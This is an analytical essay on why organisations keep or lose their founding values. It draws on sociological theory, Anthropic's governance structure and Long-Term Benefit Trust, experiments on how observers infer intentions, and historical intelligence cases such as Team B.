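Rosato's point about the future still holds despite these objections. An observer may correctly infer what an organisation's current leaders want and still be wrong about what it will do after they leave or change their minds.

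## Why an organisation's values last or shift when leaders and funders change

An organisation can keep its purpose for decades after its founders have gone, or lose it within a few years while the same people are still in charge. Sociologists and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for each outcome. An observer who knows which mechanisms apply can better predict what the organisation will do under new leaders or funders, and may also notice value drift that insiders have missed.

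### Why founding values last

Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations keep features that were common when they were founded. For example, in the mid-twentieth century, American industries older than the factory, such as farming and retail, still relied heavily on family members and the self-employed. Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons. The original arrangement may still work best, people with an interest in it may defend it, or the organisation may face too little competition for a worse arrangement to matter. An old practice is therefore weak evidence of an old value, since it may have survived only because nobody needed to replace it.

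In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations persist in their ways because of natural selection. Customers, investors and staff prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliable organisations repeat the same routines, which makes them slow to change, so the survivors tend to change slowly. Hannan and Freeman counted stated goals as part of an organisation's core, along with its form of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. They predicted that changing the core would raise the risk of failure, but a 1995 review by William Barnett and Glenn Carroll found mixed evidence for this. If the prediction is right, leaders who change an organisation's mission are taking a risk and probably have a strong reason, which could as easily be a new constraint as a new goal.

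In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's values last because of its staff. In his account, a founder's goals attract certain applicants, managers hire those who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit tend to leave. After some years, the staff resemble one another and can carry on the founder's priorities without instructions. In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues reported on personality tests of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. This supports the theory only in part, since people with similar personalities can want different things.

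Schneider's process can also turn a temporary change of plan into a lasting change of goals. Suppose the hypothetical vaccine foundation loses its main donor and reluctantly starts to patent its discoveries. The staff who joined because it published everything are the most likely to leave, and their replacements will be people who don't mind patents. If a new donor appears five years later, there may be nobody left who wants to restore the old pledge.

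### How values drift

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels described how an organisation can drift from its original goals, drawing largely on the German Social Democrats. The party had built up paid officials, newspapers and funds to win power for workers. Its officials came to depend on the organisation for their income and standing, so they avoided bold action that might provoke the state into suppressing it, and preserving the party became an end in itself.

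Robert Merton described a similar process in offices in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Managers train staff to follow rules because the rules usually serve the office's purpose, and staff become so attached to the rules that they follow them even when doing so defeats that purpose. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Means that are useful for many goals, such as money and staff, are especially likely to become ends in this way because they are easy to measure. Outsiders may not notice the change until growth conflicts with the mission.

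An organisation's values can also start to drift when it gives outsiders influence in exchange for support. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region. The authority needed local support, and it gained some by running its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to avert a threat from them. Under the influence of the colleges' allies, the authority gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and it opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil.

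The authority's leaders may have thought this an acceptable trade-off for the electricity programme, which went ahead. Selznick's account covers only one agency, so it can't show how often co-optation has such effects. But it shows that part of an organisation can acquire new operative goals even when the leader, charter and official doctrine stay the same.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended this reasoning to anyone who supplies what an organisation needs. They argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that a supplier's influence depends on how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere. A donor who provides half of a foundation's budget and can stop at any time has a lot of influence, even without a seat on the board. If that half were split equally among a hundred donors, they would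 have little influence unless they acted together. This influence is hard to see from outside, because managers can anticipate what the main donor wants and never propose anything else, so the donor doesn't need to make threats.

These pressures can affect what people believe as well as what they decide. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. When participants learned which side they represented before they read the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side in advance apparently led people to read the evidence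 in that side's favour. Employees nearly always know which side they are on, and those who own shares in their company have a reason to accept the argument that its growth serves its mission.

Motivated reasoning makes it hard to tell whether a change of plan came from new beliefs or from something else. Leaders may sincerely report learning something that they would not have come to believe if it had been expensive. An observer can check whether the organisation also learns lessons that cost it money. If every lesson of the past ten years has favoured expansion, the observer should doubt that evidence alone produced the latest one, even if the leaders are clearly sincere.

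### Hiring, socialisation and turnover

*Keeping the Faith* (1991), by J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, combines several of these processes in a computer simulation. Each simulated employee has a score for how closely they share the values that management prefers. Managers hire recruits with varying scores, and can be more or less selective. Management and co-workers then socialise employees, which changes their scores. Employees who fit the culture poorly are more likely to leave. Harrison and Carroll set the strength of each process to imitate different kinds of organisation, such as Japanese-style firms and American manufacturers.

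The average score usually stabilised even though individuals kept arriving and leaving. A culture can therefore outlast everyone who created it, as long as the organisation keeps hiring and socialising people in the same way. Harrison and Carroll's result follows from their assumptions, so it shows what these processes can produce, but not how strong they are in real firms.

Some arithmetic shows why the average settles. Let *h* be the share of staff who hold the founding values, *r* the share of staff who are new each year, and *q* the share of recruits who hold the values. If the people who leave are typical of the staff, the next year's share is:

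*h*(next year) = (1 − *r*) × *h* + *r* × *q*

Suppose that *h*, the share of staff who hold the founding values, starts at 90%, half the staff are new each year, and 40% of recruits hold those values. After a year the share is half of 90% plus half of 40%, which is 65%. It then falls to 53% and 46%, and continues towards 40%, with the gap halving each year. Turnover determines only how fast the share falls. If a tenth of the staff were new each year, the share would be 76% after three years, but it would still fall towards 40%.

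If an organisation doubles in size each year, half its staff will have been there for less than a year, even if nobody leaves. A fast-growing company could therefore lose its founding values while every founder is still there and nobody has changed their mind.

Socialisation changes the outcome. If 30% of the people who don't hold the values adopt them after each year's hiring, the share who hold them settles near 68%. Turnover now affects the final level too, because longer-serving staff have more time to adopt the values. With a tenth of the staff new each year, the share would settle near 89%. But a new leader with different aims can also use socialisation. If that leader persuades 30% of the holders to give up the founding values each year, the share falls to about 22%.

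| Half the staff new each year, and 40% of recruits hold the founding values | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 90% | 65% | 53% | 46% | 40% |
| 30% of non-holders adopt the values each year | 90% | 76% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| 30% of holders abandon the values each year | 90% | 46% | 30% | 24% | 22% |

The model's main weakness is that it counts everyone equally, although a few leaders may have more influence than the average employee. Suppose five leaders have half the influence over decisions and the other staff share the rest. If all five hold the founding values, support weighted by influence is 73% even when only 46% of the other staff hold them. If a new owner replaces the five with people who don't hold the values, weighted support immediately drops to 45%, even if 90% of the other staff still hold them, so one round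 of appointments can change support as much as three years of hiring.

In a later simulation, described in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison allowed for unequal influence. Every member influences every other, but the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people's values are. An average can therefore hide divisions. An organisation in which 60% of people hold the founding values might contain one group that agrees on most things, or two groups that have stopped listening to each other.

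### Legal locks

Founders who expect their successors to drift from the organisation's purpose can set up a legal lock, which is a rule of ownership, charter or contract meant to hold the organisation to that purpose. How well the lock works depends on who can amend it, who can sue if someone breaks it, and who pays for enforcement.

The most familiar safeguard for an organisation's values is the ban on distributing profit. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't hand it to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that the ban reassures donors who can't check what their money buys, because managers gain less by cheating them. But it does little to stop an organisation's goals from drifting in other ways. A vaccine foundation could patent its vaccine, charge a high price, pay its managers well and spend the rest on a larger laboratory,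 all without distributing any profit.

In the United States, a nonprofit's board can usually amend its statement of purpose, but it can't freely redirect money that donors gave for a particular charitable use. Major changes may need the consent of a state attorney general or a court. The attorney general can also sue, but donors and the people a charity is supposed to help usually can't, so a family that couldn't afford the vaccine would have to persuade the attorney general to take up its case. An office that oversees thousands of charities has to be selective, and it is more likely to step in over a restructuring as prominent as OpenAI's in 2025 than over a change at a small foundation.

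Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means it can pay profits to its owners but must also consider a public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

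Directors have a lot of freedom in how they strike this balance. Delaware courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise thought that Anthropic would have wide leeway in how it measured its benefit to society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, explained the effect of the legal form using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account. The form therefore protects directors who want to resist a funder, but does little to make directors resist.

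A public benefit corporation's board and a majority of its voting stock can normally amend its purpose or give up the legal form altogether. The software company Veeva Systems did the reverse, becoming a public benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it went public as a conventional company. To sue over the balancing duty in Delaware, stockholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, so about 22,500 Anthropic shares would be enough. Members of the public can't sue over this duty, even if the company's conduct harms them. Stockholders who sue would have to pay lawyers to enforce a duty that might lower the value of their own shares.

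### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added another safeguard by giving outsiders the right to choose directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which its outside lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees hold special Class T shares that let them elect an increasing number of directors in stages. There are five trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and the arrangements are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint new trustees. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they elect.

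For years, outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the public information was consistent with the Trust probably losing its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. He criticised Anthropic for keeping the trust agreement secret. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter in force shortly before the company went public and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of other share classes. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still not public.

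In May 2026, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) reported in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a supermajority of investors could remove the Trust. They called this a "kill switch" and, unlike Stein-Perlman, considered it an advantage because of what happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026) recounts that history in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their holdings in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream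 in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in their preferred direction but back off before a serious conflict. If so, the kill switch helps the Trust survive by weakening it. The Trust could influence many ordinary decisions and still give way when safety was most expensive, which is when its independence would matter most. There is little evidence for either view. Gioino counts only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors, and the third, Anthropic, has yet to face a serious test.

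Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders more power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days, while the Trust's share never expires. Employees other than the founders receive shares that vote only on certain matters.

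Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On this reading, the arrangement protects the company's purpose much better from outside investors than from its founders. The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the Trust. But hiring can change what the workforce values, so a workforce that would defend the Trust today might not after several years of rapid growth.

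The Trust's membership has changed too. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research organisation. By October 2026, the only one left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who has advised the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But a trustee's career is an imperfect guide to their priorities. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's article pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

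A vacant seat can weaken the Trust's control of the board. In early October 2026, according to loops, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats. This left the board evenly split between the Trust's directors and the others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but that majority is less secure than the charter suggests because it depends on prompt appointments.

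Enforcing the trust agreement depends heavily on people who have little reason to pay for it. Under the terms made public in 2023, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The company would have to take legal action to preserve a restraint on itself, and the stockholders would have to spend their own money to protect a body that can put safety ahead of their returns. The trustees have no financial stake, which makes them more independent but also means they gain nothing personally from a long court case.

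Voting control also doesn't remove the company's dependence on its suppliers. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering, in shares that carry no general vote. Google was also one of seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the offering. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Pfeffer and Salancik's theory implies that a supplier may not need to, if Anthropic's managers already avoid decisions that would put future deliveries at risk.

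## How observers judge intentions in experiments and government archives

Donors, regulators and journalists rarely calculate likelihood ratios when an organisation changes its plan. They explain the change less formally, in ways that may favour certain explanations regardless of the facts. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such judgements in experiments, where they control everything the observer sees. Government archives add cases in which officials had to judge a real rival's intentions, and later events showed how accurate some of their judgements were.

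### Inferring a goal from a path

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants watched an animated dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze containing three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

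Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked around the wall, participants thought it was probably not heading for B, because going through the gap would have been shorter. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after seeing the same path. Their judgement depended on the route the alien could have taken but didn't. Similarly, if the hypothetical vaccine foundation drops its pledge and patents its vaccine, the patent looks worse when a donor had offered to pay for an unpatented one.

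Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with the predictions of four models. In all four, the alien usually takes an efficient route but sometimes makes a random error. In the fixed-goal model, it pursues one goal throughout, while in the changing-goal model it can switch at any step. The subgoal model allows one stop on the way to a final goal. The last model uses only the alien's most recent move.

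All three experiments drew participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's volunteer pool. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | People | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the alien's current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
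| See the whole path, then judge the goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| See up to four complete paths, then predict a new one | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The second task most closely resembles asking what an organisation wanted all along. People who knew where the alien ended up often thought it had wanted something else earlier and then switched, rather than heading there from the start. They were more likely to infer a switch than people who judged the path as it unfolded. The changing-goal model fitted best when the chance of a new goal at each step was set to 65%, compared with 25% in the first task.

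In the third task, people inferred a subgoal when the alien kept detouring through the same spot from different starting points, and they were more confident when the detour was long. They took a single short detour for an error. An observer of an organisation might likewise dismiss one odd decision as a mistake, but infer a goal if the organisation made the same expensive decision under three different budgets.

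The mazes leave out most of what makes an organisation's goals hard to infer. Participants could see every wall, and the models were based on the assumption that the alien could too, so a new belief could not explain a change of direction, and any new constraint would have been visible. The alien also had no reason to hide its goal. Participants could agree closely with a model and still be wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers drew each path by choosing one destination and then a route to it, so participants who inferred that the alien had changed its goal agreed with the best model but were wrong about how the path was made.

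### Judging leaders who change their minds

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) compared people's opinions of leaders who abandon a moral position and leaders who abandon a practical one. They ran 15 online studies with 5,552 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*. Fradera's *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (2018) describes one in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician gave either a moral reason, such as justice, or a practical one, such as the expense of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides, and gave a second rating.

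Participants judged politicians who had started from a moral position to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even those who agreed with the new position thought so, though slightly less strongly. Fradera notes that the effect was modest and not significant in some of the studies, but the combined data supported it. Kreps and colleagues found the same pattern for business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system.

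They also tried to eliminate the effect. In one version, the leader did not depend on popular support and so had no reason to pander. Participants still saw hypocrisy, which is odd if they were inferring the leader's motives. Two explanations helped a little. Leaders who described a personally transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or who blamed outside circumstances, seemed more courageous but no less hypocritical.

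Surprise may account for part of this. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty, who suspected that people condemn others for acting against any firm stance. In one experiment, a man who had passionately championed chocolate ice cream served vanilla at a party. Participants found this more surprising and more hypocritical than when a man who mildly preferred chocolate did the same.

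Surprise is a poor guide to motives, because an event can be unlikely whether or not the leader was sincere. Suppose sincere leaders abandon 2% of their moral positions and 20% of their practical ones, while insincere leaders abandon 4% and 60%. Dropping a moral position is then far more surprising than dropping a practical one, but it only doubles the odds that the leader was insincere, while dropping a practical position triples them.

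People may also object to the benefit a leader gained from the original stance. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* covers work by Daniel Effron and colleagues on why some followers forgive an inconsistency that others condemn. In their model, people condemn it when they see it as a claim to undeserved moral credit. The vaccine foundation's pledge attracted donations and idealistic staff, so on this account its supporters would feel cheated even if the founders had been sincere.

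Observers' own values also affect their judgments. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people were more likely to attribute a change to someone's "true self" if it was a change for the better. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a replication of that work, explains that what counted as better depended on the participant's political views. Two observers can therefore see the same change in a person and disagree about whether it revealed that person's true self. These experiments were about individuals, and someone who sees a hidden goal behind a company's broken promise reasons in the opposite direction, treating a change they dislike as the revealing one.

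The philosopher Kyle Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that such studies omit details about leaders that people normally use to tell a real change of mind from a hollow one. Teeny and colleagues' last experiment supports this. Participants judged a man who voted for capital punishment less hypocritical when they read that he had happened to hear speakers make a moral case for it before the vote. Regulators and journalists can usually look for such details, so they may judge real leaders more carefully than participants judge a politician described in two paragraphs.

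### Whether new information excuses a reversal

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the effect of explaining a reversal as a change in beliefs. Participants read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In some versions, the American president threatened to send troops and then didn't. Some participants also read that the president had received new information showing that intervening was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed.

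Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that 39% of Levendusky and Horowitz's participants approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, while 33% approved of one who stayed out from the start. The difference was not statistically significant, so the new information removed the penalty for backing down but did not clearly make it more popular than staying out.

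Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 2,226 people and added a scenario in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. This scenario is closer to a company dropping a promise of restraint.

| What the president did | Approval with no explanation | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
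| Threatened force and used it | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

Abandoning a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, while abandoning a promise of restraint lowered it by 12. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the promise to mean "at this time". Among participants who received no explanation, those who saw a broken promise to stay out were also 8 points more likely than those who saw a broken threat to assume that the president had learned something new. If audiences are this forgiving about restraint, promising it constrains a leader only weakly.

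An important limitation is that the script presented the new information as fact, whereas a real audience has only the leader's word. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, came closer to real conditions by testing whether Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty by describing a retreat as being in America's interest. Both could, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted the justification. Public reaction may therefore be an unreliable way to keep organisations honest, because a leader with a hidden goal can offer the same justification just as easily.

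At first sight, Kreps's participants were much harder to satisfy than these participants. One reason may be that sending troops is partly a practical decision, and people expect leaders to respond to intelligence when making it. The researchers also asked different questions, and a voter can approve of how a president handled a crisis while still thinking the president is a hypocrite.

These experiments measure how people interpret a change of plan, but they can't show whether people judge intentions correctly. The politicians were invented or the decisions hypothetical, so there was no real motive for participants to get right or wrong. Testing accuracy requires cases in which the real motives later became known.

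### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Governments have strong reasons to judge a rival's intentions correctly, and many eventually open their files. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Ronald Reagan's.

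Political scientists had three main theories of how governments judge a rival's intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, governments look at the size and growth of the rival's armed forces. According to the military doctrine thesis, they look at whether those forces are preparing to attack or defend. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at other costly actions, such as invading a country or leaving an international organisation. Global Policy's *Book Review* of Yarhi-Milo's later book on the subject notes that all three theories rely on costly signals and treat a government as if it made a single assessment.

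Yarhi-Milo's alternative, the selective attention thesis, predicts that people within one government will focus on different evidence. Political leaders give most weight to vivid information, which is personal and emotionally involving, and above all to their own meetings with the other side. They also use their existing theories about the rival to decide which signals are credible. Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons, because tracking them is part of their mission and weapons are relatively easy to count. Over time, the agencies develop expertise in this evidence and come to base their predictions about intentions on it.

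In the British case, Germany sent many costly signals. It left the League of Nations, put troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria. Officials who already distrusted Hitler took these acts seriously, while others explained them away. All the decision-makers Yarhi-Milo studied relied heavily on private assurances and personal impressions. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

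Carter began with high hopes for relations with the Soviet Union. He and two senior advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, had different expectations of the Soviets and revised their views at different times. For Carter, the turning point was the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Six months earlier, he had personally asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop intervening in Africa, and according to Global Policy he felt angry and betrayed by the invasion. The intelligence agencies kept writing about Soviet military strength, and members of the administration disregarded much of their analysis because it didn't help with political questions.

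Reagan moved in the opposite direction. In 1985 and 1986, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, judged the Soviets mainly by their past actions, but by 1987 they were paying more attention to Mikhail Gorbachev's current actions. Their views changed most after repeated friendly meetings. Yarhi-Milo said in a *Q&A* interview (Debenedetti, 2016) that American intelligence reports had described Gorbachev's accommodating posture as a ploy to give the Soviet Union time to grow stronger, but Reagan essentially ignored them.

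Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the behaviour and capabilities theses. The Reagan case is less decisive than it looks, because the meetings coincided with costly acts. In December 1987, Gorbachev signed a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, and within months he announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan. These acts could have made even an observer who had never met him more trusting. The invasion of Afghanistan was also a costly act as well as a personal affront to Carter. The British case separates the two kinds of evidence best, because the private assurances conflicted with the costly acts and Chamberlain relied on the assurances.

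Chamberlain and Reagan both thought they could judge a rival leader's sincerity in person, and only Reagan was right, so these cases don't show that leaders should trust their impressions. The agencies' method of counting missiles did no better in Reagan's case, because it measured what the Soviet Union could do, which changed more slowly than what Gorbachev wanted.

### Whether past conduct shapes later judgements

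Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) challenges the assumption that a state which breaks its word will find it harder to persuade others the next time. Most people assume the same about organisations. Press compared two theories of how leaders decide whether to believe a country's threat. In one, they look at whether the country kept its word in the past. In the other, which he called the "current calculus", they ask whether it has the power to carry out this threat and enough at stake to want to.

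Press examined German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and British and American views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Berlin case gives the clearest result. In 1958, Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He later issued a similar demand and let that lapse too. Press found that Western leaders did not take each threat less seriously than the last, as they would have if they had judged credibility by past conduct. He attributed this to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces.

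Other evidence suggests that leaders do judge opponents by their past conduct. Hitler told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were worms. Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studies of crises miss the cases where reputation matters most. A country with a reputation for standing firm faces fewer challenges, so those cases never become crises. In their statistical analysis, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new disputes.

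Press asked whether leaders believed that a rival would carry out a threat, which is a narrower question than whether the rival had good intentions. His finding supports the conclusion that in an emergency leaders pay more attention to a rival's present power and interests than to its record, but it doesn't show that they are right to ignore the record.

### Team B

In 1976, critics thought that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet threat. In response, its director, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment in which outside experts examined the same intelligence as the agency's analysts and wrote competing reports. The best-known group, usually called Team B, assessed Soviet strategic objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

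Pipes's group, Team B, accused the CIA of relying too much on hard data about weapons and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The complaint was reasonable, and it resembles what Yarhi-Milo later found about intelligence agencies. Team B relied more on Soviet doctrine and history, and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

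Some of Team B's predictions were precise enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who had worked at the US arms control agency, reported in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the actual number was 235. The CIA's own forecasts were also too high. In 1983, the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on weapons had hardly grown since 1976.

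Team B's treatment of submarines was a worse error than its bomber forecast. It looked for evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without using sound, and found none. It then suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system that could do this. If finding evidence of a secret system would have made its existence more likely, then searching and finding none must make it less likely, if only slightly, so observers who count both results as support for their suspicion are no longer testing it.

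Soviet leaders might have sought superiority but been unable to afford it, so the bomber count doesn't settle what they wanted. Better evidence came after the Cold War from interviews with former Soviet officials and officers. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a Pentagon-sponsored study by John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull, used these interviews to conclude that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Moscow feared an American attack. Retired officials have a reason to remember themselves as peaceful, and Warsaw Pact war plans did involve the use of nuclear weapons. But leaders who dread a nuclear war may still prepare to fight one, and Team B had treated the preparations as evidence that Soviet leaders wished to win such a war.

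### From states to companies

The psychological findings probably apply to companies, since the same kinds of people are judging and Kreps and colleagues found their effect for business leaders as well as politicians. Fradera reports that people were especially critical of leaders who gave up a moral position for practical reasons. A company that presents a safety pledge as a moral duty and later drops it because of competition should therefore expect accusations of hypocrisy whether or not it was sincere, so those accusations are weak evidence about its goals.

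Yarhi-Milo's findings apply less directly to companies, because the documents cover only governments. Still, ministers, investors and journalists do meet chief executives, and they may be as confident as Chamberlain was in what they learn from those meetings. Analysts who track a company's chips, staff and spending are more like the intelligence agencies. They measure convergent means, which reveal little about what the company wants. Observers could guard against both habits by asking which costly actions the company has taken, and whether they would hold the same view if they had never met its leaders.

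Press's finding may be less relevant to a company in ordinary times than to a state in a crisis. Companies deal with the same customers, lenders and employees every year, and courts enforce some of their promises, so they can lose business if they repeatedly break commitments. A company that no longer needed those people would be closer to the situation Press studied, where present power and interests mattered more than past behaviour.

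People who judge a company's intentions often stand to gain or lose from what they conclude. An investor who decides that a founder is untrustworthy may have to sell at a loss, while a rival or a campaigner may benefit from the same conclusion. Government analysts have their own biases, but they seldom have a financial stake in the country they are assessing.

Team B's bomber forecast was wrong, but it gave a number and a date, so others could find the mistake. Someone who suspects a company of having a hidden goal can likewise write down in advance which commitment they expect the company to drop, by when, and what conduct would count against the suspicion.

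## Statistical studies of whether words, leaders and funding predict conduct

Knowing how often companies drop commitments in general helps in predicting whether a particular company will drop one. Researchers have measured this rate for one kind of published target. Others have compared large numbers of organisations to test whether stated values, a new chief executive or nonprofit status predicts what an organisation does. These researchers could observe what organisations did under different conditions but not their motives, and their conclusions depended heavily on which organisations they compared.

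### Stated values and employees' views

Between June and October 2011, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales checked the website of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, for advertised values (*The Value of Corporate Culture*, 2013). They found that 85% of the companies had a section on their values or culture. About 80% listed innovation or something similar, and 70% listed integrity or a related word such as honesty or accountability.

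Companies that advertised integrity had no better profit margins than those that didn't, and faced about as many class action lawsuits. Investors didn't value them more highly relative to their assets either. They did better only on customer satisfaction, scoring about 3 points higher on a 100-point index, but just 106 companies had data on this.

An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), contains a more direct test. For 197 of the companies, the researchers also had surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. They checked whether employees rated integrity higher at companies that advertised it, and did the same for eight other values. The correlations were all close to zero. Managers' answers showed no correlation either, so a failure to communicate the official values to junior staff doesn't explain the result.

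Companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation on their websites, so the websites did contain some information about conduct. But companies have to apply to take part in the survey, so the sample probably leaves out many that treat their staff badly. This could hide a correlation that exists among companies in general.

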